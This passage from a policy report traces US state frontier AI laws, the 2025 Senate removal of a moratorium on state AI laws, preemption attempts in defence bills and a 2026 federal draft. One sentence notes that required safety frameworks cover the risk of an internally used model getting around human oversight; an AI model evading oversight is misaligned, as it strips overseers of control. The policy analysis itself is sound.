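HB 286 might have failed even without White House opposition. The memo had not mentioned Fiefia's other bill that session, on companion chatbots, and Schultz promised to move that bill forward. PRIA (2026) records that the chatbot bill passed the House 68 to 1 on February 20 but lost in the Senate, 12 to 15, on March 5, although Cullimore was one of its sponsors. The tracker shows that HB 286 never left the House, although Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that it died in the Senate.

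### Florida, Michigan and Massachusetts

Florida's bill got one stage further than Utah's before meeting the same obstacle. Governor Ron DeSantis, a Republican, backed an "AI Bill of Rights", a broader bill about people's dealings with AI and not strictly a frontier AI bill. The Florida Senate passed it in early March 2026. House Speaker Daniel Perez, also a Republican, then said he would not bring it up and that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, Axios reported. A governor who supports a bill is likely to sign it, but can't force the speaker to hold a vote.

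Michigan's HB 4668 would require outside audits of frontier developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the bill in June 2026 as far from final approval and said the audit requirement might be dropped, as happened in California. Massachusetts' S. 2630, also at an early stage in June, would not require audits, but developers would have to disclose whether they use outside auditors.

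CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals have failed while moderate ones have become law. This fits SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act well, but not Utah, where the House let a moderate bill die, or Illinois, where a bill with mandatory audits passed almost unopposed. A bill's fate seems to depend less on its content than CSIS suggests, and more on the views of whoever controls the next vote.

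### Illinois requires audits

Illinois lawmakers started 2026 with several competing bills. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, introduced SB 3312, which would have required published safety frameworks and incident reports. SB 3261 combined similar duties with child protection plans and would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic supported SB 3261, according to Fortune (2026).

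Neither bill became law. Edly-Allen's bill went to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee in February and gained ten cosponsors. The Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *AI Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Much of the proposal survived in another bill with the same title, which the Senate had passed one day earlier.

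Illinois passed its frontier AI law through SB 315, which had begun in January 2025 as an amendment to a law on predatory lending. According to Digital Policy Alert, a floor amendment replaced the bill's entire text with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Senate passed it on May 21 and the House followed the next week. MeriTalk reported the votes as 52 to 5 and 110 to 0. Using an older bill let the sponsors pass a frontier AI law while SB 3312 sat in committee. Counting bills by number can therefore mislead, because it would record SB 3312 as a rejected frontier AI bill and SB 315 as an enacted lending bill.

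Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* compares the law with its two predecessors. Its main terms are:

- It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53.
- From January 2027, a large developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state emergency management agency and pay a share of that agency's costs.
- Developers must report critical safety incidents by the same deadlines as in New York, usually 72 hours.
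- From January 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.
- The attorney general can seek the same maximum penalties as in New York. Private citizens can't sue under the act.
- A developer can meet some duties by complying with an equivalent federal regime, if that regime also requires independent audits.

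The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars payment that depends on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The act copies SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so it has the same gap, which the Hugging Face hack exposed.

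Trade groups opposed the audits. TechNet argued that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, asked lawmakers on the day of the House vote to reject the bill, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Auditors do have few settled standards for AI safety, but the audit is fairly narrow. It checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework required.

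The audit's main limitation is that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something dangerous, as Scott Wisor pointed out in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, wanted outside experts to judge the risks of the models themselves. Illinois did not restore the ban on unsafe releases that California and New York had dropped.

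The audits probably survived because of two differences from California. On the day the House passed the bill, Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, said he would sign it, so the sponsors didn't need to weaken it for him. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, endorsed SB 315, as did Anthropic. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company's AI policy now centered on passing a series of similar state laws. Large developers already had to write a framework for California, which made a third law with similar terms easier to accept. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market.

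The law still left out SB 3261's liability for harm to children, which its supporters had asked for. Compared with the earlier laws, though, Illinois is the clearest case so far of frontier AI restrictions passing largely intact.

### A liability shield in the same committee

Illinois also considered a bill that would have reduced developers' liability. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, a day after Edly-Allen filed SB 3312. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for critical harms caused by its model if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. According to a WIRED article quoted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), the bill defined these harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at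 least $1 billion in property damage.

A company acts "recklessly" if it knows of a serious risk and ignores it. A developer whose mere carelessness led to a hundred deaths could normally face negligence claims, but SB 3444 would have blocked them. In return, the developer would have had to publish documents much like those that SB 53 already required from the largest companies, so the bill would have been deregulatory overall.

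OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April, and experts told Fortune the bill was unlikely to pass. Lehane later said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that OpenAI had never backed the liability shield. That account is hard to reconcile with the bill's official summary, which opens with the shield.

SB 3444 and SB 3312 both went to the Senate's AI and Social Media committee on February 18, got the same extensions, and went back to Assignments on May 22. The committee stage therefore held up deregulation as well as regulation. Supporters of regulation had enough votes to use another bill, but nobody revived the shield in SB 3444.

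One failed bill doesn't show that state veto points usually stop deregulation, especially one whose best-known supporter had backed away from it. In 2026, Colorado's legislature did substantially scale back its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination.

### After the 2026 elections

Term limits kept Newsom, DeSantis and Michigan's Gretchen Whitmer from running again in November 2026, so all three states will get new governors in January 2027. The change matters most in California, where Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and helped shape SB 53. In Florida, the new governor's view will matter little if the House again refuses to take up a bill.

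Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, was not on the ballot. In September 2026 he called for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports, two of the main elements of HB 286 (Gehrke 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Because he was urging Congress to set a national framework, his position does not commit him to signing a state law, but it makes a veto less likely.

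Fiefia won a seat in the Utah Senate after beating the sitting senator, Dan McCay, in the June Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. Opposition from the White House evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him, although the primary was about more than one bill. From January he can introduce a frontier AI bill in the Senate, but it would still need a vote in the House, where leaders set aside the last one.

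## How the Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier AI law, the US House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The moratorium took up a few paragraphs of a very large budget bill. Less than six weeks later, the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Despite that margin, a five-year version had seemed likely to pass only hours earlier.

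### What the House passed

The House passed the bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an archived copy of the AI section, shows two main parts. The first gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. The second barred states and local governments from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The ban covered much more than chatbots, because an automated decision system could be any process based on statistics or data analysis that produced a score or recommendation to influence a human decision.

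The moratorium's exceptions were narrow. States could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, and provisions that carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added the criminal exception shortly before the floor vote, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. Some supporters said that the moratorium also spared generally applicable laws, such as consumer protection laws that treat AI like any other product. Weil (2025), in *The House Reconciliation Bill’s AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, found no support for this in the text. The exception that mentions such laws has three conditions joined by "and", so a law must meet all of them. Few consumer protection laws would meet the first, which is that the law's main purpose must be to make AI easier to deploy.

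SB 53 and the RAISE Act were moving through the California and New York legislatures at the time. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing such laws but not from passing them, so both bills could still have become law. But until mid-2035, no attorney general could have fined a developer for failing to publish a safety protocol or report an incident. The House text specifically ruled out documentation requirements for AI models, which include those duties. The *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counted the RAISE Act and laws like SB 1047 among those at risk.

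A state could perhaps have kept its frontier AI law enforceable by making violations a crime. That would have been strange, given how much alarm a single perjury clause had caused in the debate over SB 1047.

Congress has blocked state regulation before without putting much federal policy in its place. Weil's closest examples are the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred state taxes on internet access, and the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred state rules on airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Both were far narrower than the AI moratorium, which Weil called unprecedented because it was so broad and came with no substantial federal policy on the same risks.

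### Why the sponsors used a budget bill

As an ordinary bill, the moratorium would have needed 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Republicans held 53 seats, so at least seven members of the Democratic caucus would have had to help, and Weil thought it almost certainly lacked that support. Reconciliation, the special procedure for budget bills, reduced the requirement to a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate’s Byrd Rule* (2025) explains the rules, which in outline work like this:

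1. The House and Senate adopt a budget resolution, which directs particular committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts.
2. Those committees write provisions to meet their targets, and the provisions go into one bill.
3. Before the bill reaches the Senate floor, the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, hears both parties argue about which provisions break the Byrd rule. Sponsors generally remove or rewrite the ones she advises against.
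4. The Senate debates the bill for a limited time. The debate ends by itself, so nobody needs 60 votes to end it.
5. Senators vote on amendments one after another, often through the night, in what they call a vote-a-rama.
6. Any senator can raise a point of order against text that breaks the Byrd rule. If the presiding officer agrees, that text comes out and the rest of the bill stays. Keeping it takes 60 votes.
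7. The Senate passes the bill by simple majority, and the House has to agree to any changes.

The Senate adopted the Byrd rule because committees had been using reconciliation to pass provisions unrelated to the budget. Senator Robert Byrd complained in 1985 that one bill contained 122 of them. The rule has six tests, and two mattered for the moratorium. A provision must change federal spending or revenue, or set the terms and conditions on which the government spends or collects money. Its effect on the budget must also be more than "merely incidental" to its effect on policy.

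The second test is a matter of judgment, and a sponsor can sometimes pass it by rewriting the policy in terms of money. In 2015, Republicans tried to use reconciliation to repeal the requirement that most Americans have health insurance. The repeal would have saved a great deal of money, but the parliamentarian advised against it because the policy change far outweighed the savings. The Senate's version then kept the requirement but cut the tax penalty for breaking it to zero. The parliamentarian accepted this, although some people argued that it had the same effect as repeal.

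The argument that the House moratorium was budgetary was weak. The $500 million was federal spending, but the Department of Commerce could use it to update its computers whether or not Colorado enforced its AI laws. Weil compared the moratorium with a minimum wage increase that the parliamentarian had advised against in 2021, even though the increase would have greatly affected the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, acknowledged that opponents might challenge the provision under the Byrd rule and planned a separate bill, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025).

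### From a ban to a spending condition

Cruz's committee released its own version on June 5. It made the moratorium a condition for receiving money from Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal program that pays states to extend internet access. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025) reported that the new text added $500 million for AI infrastructure, which states could get only if they paused their AI regulations.

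In a letter included in a Senate Commerce Committee release, the committee's Democrats asked Cruz to hold a markup instead of "fast tracking" the text to the floor. Skipping the markup removed one veto point and the usual opportunity to find out how a complicated text would work.

On June 21, Senate Democrats announced that the parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, had advised that the new version complied with the Byrd rule. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) called this "a surprise move". The moratorium would therefore not need 60 votes, but the Byrd rule had still weakened it from a rule that bound every state to, at least on paper, a condition of a grant.

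How much dilution there had been depended on how much money a state would lose by enforcing its AI laws. Cruz said that only the new $500 million was at stake. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said it was the whole program. Split evenly among fifty states, which is only an illustration because the real shares differ, the two amounts compare as follows:

| Money at risk | Total | Average per state |
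| --- | --- | --- |
| New AI funding only | $500 million | $10 million |
| Existing broadband program | $42.45 billion | $849 million |

A state that cared about its AI laws could easily give up $10 million, but few governors would be willing to lose $849 million, especially if they had promised rural voters internet access.

The first Senate text supported Cantwell. It let the Commerce Department claw back money already committed to the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025). On June 25, Cruz released a revision that called the moratorium a "temporary pause" and the new funding optional. Cantwell replied in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that the revision still held $42 billion "hostage". Arnold and Bullock (2025), in the LawAI legal commentary *Two Byrd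 Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, also thought that a court would most likely read the text as applying to the entire BEAD program.

The last version of the text, which the Congressional Record (2025) prints in full, shows why the two senators could keep disagreeing. The pause applied only to states that accepted some of the new AI money, so a state could safely stay out by refusing it. But if a state took the money and then broke the pause, the department could take back "grant funds awarded to" it, and the text did not limit this to the new funds. A state that accepted its $10 million might therefore have put its whole broadband grant at risk.

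Arnold and Bullock also found a problem unrelated to the amount. The text barred participating states from enforcing their AI laws, and courts have let private companies sue under similar wording in airline law. An AI company could therefore have blocked a state law in court even if the Commerce Department had no complaint. They argued that a state's promise not to enforce a law can be a condition of a grant, but a third party's right to sue can't. As far as they could tell, MacDonough had not ruled on this point. She did clear Cruz's revised text, and Cruz declared the Byrd rule issue "settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

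The sponsors tied the moratorium to broadband funding to avoid the 60-vote hurdle, but this hurt it politically. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concluded that the link "backfired", because advocacy groups could warn states about losing money for internet access. This gave people in rural states a reason to object even if they had no interest in AI regulation.

### The patchwork argument and its replies

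Supporters mainly argued that fifty states would produce a patchwork of conflicting laws. In statements that Cruz's committee collected, the US Chamber of Commerce said a patchwork would hit small businesses hardest, and the American Innovators Network, a start-up group, described compliance as "a complete barrier to entry". Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, called the moratorium a pragmatic compromise that would give Congress time to get regulation right. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Meta and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios also backed the measure.

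Counting state AI bills exaggerates the patchwork problem, because few of them become law and many of those that do are similar. *Congress Might Block State AI Laws for a Decade* gives the example of deceptive AI-generated election material, which at least eight states, including Alabama, California and Texas, had penalized. A small company still has to read each state's law, even when the laws are similar. The patchwork argument is strongest for businesses that sell AI tools for hiring or lending across many states.

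The patchwork argument for the moratorium is much weaker for frontier AI bills. No state had a frontier AI law when the House voted, so there was no patchwork to remove. The three states that have since enacted one put their heavier duties on the same few large developers, which can handle differences in requirements, such as reporting deadlines, by meeting the strictest version everywhere.

The argument for federal control is stronger for frontier models. IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers* quotes a speaker at an IAPP event who said that some state bills regulate "fundamental national security questions" and that a patchwork of frontier rules would be "really damaging". National security is a federal responsibility, and a federal agency can see classified evidence that a state office can't. But this is a reason to have a federal frontier law, and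 the moratorium didn't include one. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, similarly complained that the provision as a whole offered "nothing in return at the federal level" (PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

Supporters answered that the pause would give Congress time to write national rules, but it might just as easily have removed the pressure to write them. A company that dislikes state laws has a reason to support a federal law that replaces them, even one that imposes some duties. Under the moratorium, the company would already have been free of most state laws for ten years, and it could have used every veto point in Congress to block new federal rules.

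The Senate's version would also have done little to end the patchwork of state laws. If Cruz was right that the condition was optional, California and New York could have refused the new money and kept their laws, while states with less to protect took it and paused theirs. Companies would still have faced different rules in different states, including the two whose frontier bills worried them most. The provision could have made the rules uniform only if Cantwell was right that states couldn't afford to refuse.

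The other main argument was competition with China. Cruz's committee said the provision would help the United States "beat China in the AI race". This argument holds only if state laws would slow American developers enough to matter, and none of the supporters the committee quoted estimated how much the laws would slow them. A ban on unsafe release like SB 1047's might have slowed them that much, but a duty to publish a safety plan seems less likely to.

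### Letters from the states

State officials of both parties objected to losing their powers. Cantwell's Senate Commerce Committee release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. In a June 3 letter, more than 260 state legislators wrote that AI would raise "some of the most important public policy questions of our time" and asked Congress to leave states free to respond (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

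The Republican governors probably had the most influence, because Democratic senators already opposed the moratorium. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Trump's press secretary in his first term, led their letter opposing it. A majority of Republican governors signed the letter, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPLN. Parents whose children had died after being harmed online also appealed to senators.

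Conservatives outside government were split. The Heritage Foundation opposed the moratorium, while Americans for Prosperity and the Club for Growth supported it. Mike Davis, an activist, called the moratorium "AI amnesty" for big technology companies and urged viewers of Steve Bannon's show to phone their senators. He also texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to another Associated Press story, carried by MarketBeat. Adam Thierer of the conservative-leaning R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium in 2024, thought Republican hostility to large technology companies had been decisive (Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*).

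### The five-year compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the moratorium's most prominent Republican critic. Tennessee is a center of the music industry, and its ELVIS Act protects performers against AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn also wanted states to be able to protect children online until Congress passed a law such as the Kids Online Safety Act.

On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a new text that cut the pause from ten years to five. It also listed examples of generally applicable state laws that could stay in force, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, deceptive business practices and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The new text dropped the House version's requirement that such a law have the promotion of AI as its main purpose.

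To stay in force, a state law had to deal with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on it. The same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could well find its burden disproportionate. Tennessee, Blackburn's state, might then have lost the law she was trying to save. They thought the wording would at least lead to a lot of litigation.

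The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* argued instead that the new language only clarified what was already true, since the moratorium had always exempted generally applicable laws such as civil rights law and product recalls. This fairly describes what the Senate text tried to do for broad, older laws. But Blackburn was worried about newer laws that states had written because of AI, which are the most likely to burden AI more than other technologies.

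For the same reason, the compromise offered nothing to supporters of frontier AI bills. Frontier AI laws apply only to AI, and catastrophic risk was not among the listed examples. In any state that took the money, such a law would have been unenforceable until mid-2030. The compromise also left out the House's exception for criminal penalties, so a state could not have avoided the pause by adding criminal penalties to its law.

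More than 130 organizations attacked the deal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reported that Blackburn abandoned it on the evening of June 30, less than 24 hours after making it. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*). She then joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole section. Its other backers were Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Nextgov's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

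### Which senators decided it

Deleting the moratorium required a simple majority. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to delete it, only four of the 53 Republicans had to join them for the amendment to pass 51 to 49. Three would have produced a 50–50 tie, and an amendment fails on a tie.

By June 30, at least five Republican senators seemed likely to vote against the moratorium. News From The States expected Josh Hawley of Missouri, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin to do so, and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Susan Collins of Maine also opposed it. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their states already had valuable AI laws, and that some objected to putting popular internet grants at risk.

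Blackburn supported the compromise while it lasted. With her in favor, Hawley, Moran and Johnson would have brought the opposition to only 50 votes, assuming the new text had won none of them over. Vice President JD Vance could have broken the tie in its favor, so the compromise would have passed unless Collins or another Republican also opposed it. Blackburn's change of mind was therefore the most important event of the final day, though Collins's opposition might have defeated the compromise without hers. Cruz told the Senate that the deal "would have passed easily". He had an interest in saying so, but Steyer, who opposed the moratorium, also thought it had looked as if it might survive.

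Another reason for Republican leaders to avoid a fight over the moratorium was that they could barely pass the budget bill containing it. The Senate passed the bill 51 to 50 on July 1, with three Republicans opposed and Vance breaking the tie. One more Republican vote against the bill would have defeated it. The House had passed its version by a single vote and still had to approve the Senate's changes. Reconciliation meant the moratorium didn't need Democratic votes, but it also tied an AI provision that many Republicans disliked to tax cuts that nearly all of them wanted, so the moratorium was easier to give up if they had to choose.

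### Why the vote was 99 to 1

The *Congressional Record* shows how a close contest ended in a lopsided vote. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had arranged for the Senate to consider the five-year compromise first and then Blackburn's amendment to delete the section. Cruz called up the compromise and said that Trump had told him the night before that it was terrific. Before withdrawing it, he blamed its collapse on "outside interests", including China, Governor Newsom and left-wing groups.

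With the compromise gone, senators could only keep the existing text or delete it. Cruz said many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted.

Blackburn thanked Cruz for his efforts and argued that Congress should not stop the states from regulating AI. "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology," she said, listing bills on online privacy and digital imitations that it had failed to pass. She asked for a roll call, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment removing the moratorium. Opponents of preemption have quoted that count ever since. If she had accepted Cruz's suggestion, the Senate would have removed the moratorium without a recorded count.

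Cruz voted to delete his own provision, as did every other Republican who had supported it, except possibly Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Tillis, who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. The result was no longer in doubt by then, so a senator who voted to keep it would have gained nothing and would have gone on record against governors, attorneys general and bereaved parents. The unrelated amendments voted on just before and just after both failed 47 to 53, matching the two parties' seats.

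The vote therefore shows only that almost no senator would defend the moratorium after it had lost, not that 99 senators opposed it, let alone federal preemption. The real opposition included the Democratic caucus and at least a handful of Republicans, and nobody knows how many more would have voted against the ten-year ban if their votes had mattered. The moratorium counts as deregulation that the Senate weakened and then blocked.

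The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3 by 218 to 214, and Trump signed it the next day, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. Supporters of preemption kept trying after the 99 to 1 vote. Later that month, the administration's AI Action Plan again proposed withholding broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. By November, Quinlan reported, House Republican leaders were trying to attach a new ban to the annual defence bill, which would need 60 votes in the Senate.

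## Preemption and safety rules in defence bills and stand-alone bills

Supporters of preemption turned to the annual defence bill in November 2025, four months after the Senate had removed the moratorium from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. Using the defence bill would have let them avoid a committee vote and a separate floor vote, but they would still have needed 60 votes in the Senate, and they gave up after about two weeks. In 2026 they and their opponents turned to stand-alone bills, none of which became law. Most of these bills would have added duties for AI developers instead of removing them.

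### Why sponsors use the defence bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets funding levels and authorities for the US military, and the Senate Armed Services Committee notes that Congress enacts one every year. Most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has been part of an NDAA, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

An ordinary AI bill has to win a committee vote, get time on the House floor, find 60 senators willing to end debate and avoid a veto. At each stage, members judge it on its own. A measure attached to the defence bill travels differently:

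1. The Armed Services Committee in each chamber writes a version of the defence bill, and each chamber can amend its version.
2. Leaders of the two committees negotiate a compromise text. Sponsors of unrelated measures ask them to include those too.
3. Each chamber votes on the whole compromise. In the Senate, ending debate still takes 60 votes.
4. The president signs or vetoes the whole bill.

When an AI measure is attached to a defence bill, the committee that normally handles AI may never vote on it. The people to persuade are the chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), for instance, is addressed to those four.

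The defence bill's popularity also makes the 60-vote hurdle easier to clear. The Senate passed its fiscal 2026 version by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025). Assuming the same 77 senators would otherwise have voted to end debate, a version with preemption could have lost 17 of them and still reached 60.

A senator who dislikes a provision attached to a defence bill has to compare the whole package with having no defence bill that year. Many will accept a provision they would have voted against on its own. But the negotiators also want a defence bill, so they have little reason to accept a provision that might lose it votes. Attaching a measure removes some veto points and gives more power to the negotiators who write the compromise.

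### The attempt of November 2025

Neither chamber had put preemption in the version of the defence bill it passed, MacKenzie noted in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, raised the idea on November 17, when negotiators hoped to finish the compromise within days. Trump endorsed it the next evening, writing "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" in a post that Quinlan quotes. He also complained that some states wanted to build "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) into AI models.

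David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the late push. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025), a Bloomberg story, reported that Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a federal standard that would preempt state rules. It also reported that the industry had aimed its lobbying particularly at regulation in New York and California. Hochul had not yet acted on the RAISE Act, so a federal law passed that December might have preempted it before she decided.

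The public never saw a text. The Bloomberg story reported that some proposals circulating in Congress would have replaced state rules with a narrow set of federal standards, while others apparently offered no replacement. Without a text, Scalise could not show doubtful Republicans that their states' laws on children or performers would survive. Opponents could object to preemption in any form, as more than 200 state legislators did in a letter against "any preemption language" in the bill, quoted in The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian outlet.

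Several prominent Republicans opposed the plan, including Governors DeSantis and Sanders and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who said that "federalism must be preserved". Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the provision "a poison pill", meaning that it could kill the bill carrying it. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology told Quinlan there was no argument that it had "anything to do with defense". Congress often puts unrelated measures in the defence bill, which weakens that objection, but it probably mattered to those responsible for the bill. Members of the defence committees in both chambers resisted the addition.

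On December 2, John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said the White House was still seeking wording to preserve states' rights, but that "both sides are kind of dug in". The same day, Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and said Republican leaders would look for another. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, replied that the "terrible provision" should "remain OUT", according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws on December 11.

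There was no roll call like the one in July, so it is hard to say who stopped the proposal. Schatz's threat was credible. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so at least 24 of the 77 votes for the October bill came from the Democratic caucus. If 18 of those senators had refused to end debate on a bill with preemption, the defence bill would have stalled. Objections from Republican governors and defence committee members made that risk harder to justify. Neenan (2025), in *Scalise*, also describes fierce opposition from Democrats and from several Republican lawmakers and governors. The attempt still counts as deregulation that Congress blocked.

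The rest of the bill passed. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a strong emphasis on getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly, with some recognition of its risks. Kraus notes that the final act had a title on AI and other emerging technologies. The negotiators were clearly willing to legislate on AI, as long as the AI provisions didn't endanger the bill.

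### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Republican leaders do not appear to have tried preemption again in the next year's defence bill. A late attempt remained possible in mid-November 2026, because the bill was still pending and the 2025 proposal had surfaced only during the final negotiations.

The new bill was also a less attractive vehicle. The House passed its version in July 2026 by only 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). If two supporters had switched sides, the bill would have failed on a tie. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's version, not one that the full Senate had passed.

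Other AI provisions did become an issue. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave out export controls that he thought would hurt the AI chip industry. These controls would limit companies that sell chips abroad, but would not govern how developers handle dangerous models.

A different provision could have affected developers more directly. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Antitrust law limits agreements between competitors, so rival laboratories that agree to delay a release could risk breaking it. An exemption would partly deregulate AI companies, but it could also make it easier for them to agree to restrain themselves.

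### What the White House asked Congress to do

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that Trump had called for in his December order. In it, the White House recommended that Congress set a national AI standard, but members still had to turn the recommendations into a bill and get it through both chambers.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* argued for quick federal action. It repeated the patchwork argument and added that each month of delay would let more states legislate and more businesses adapt to conflicting rules. It also argued that there was a rare opening because both parties agreed that federal action was necessary.

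The article was right that states would keep legislating, as Illinois did in July. But the parties agreed less than it suggested, because they wanted different federal action. WCBM's *White House continues its push to advance AI action plan as Congress* reported that Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, told a House hearing that Congress should not preempt state protections while "we do nothing to pass legislation ourselves". Her objection is compatible with preemption if it comes with federal protections. Obernolte and Trahan tried to write a bill on roughly those terms.

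### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

The first title of the 269-page draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) covers frontier AI governance. Two more members from each party joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms.

The draft's duties closely follow those in SB 53. They would apply to companies above the same threshold of $500 million in annual revenue and use a similar definition of catastrophic risk. These companies would have to publish a framework covering much the same subjects, including the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight.

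Under the draft, a developer could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation, while California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. A company that went 30 days without a required framework could therefore owe up to $30 million. The draft would also require audits twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois.

In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. It would leave alone state laws on how people use or deploy AI. A document from Trahan's office listed some of the laws affected:

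- California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data
- part of California's SB 942, on marking AI-generated content
- the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, which the document said the bill would "federalize".

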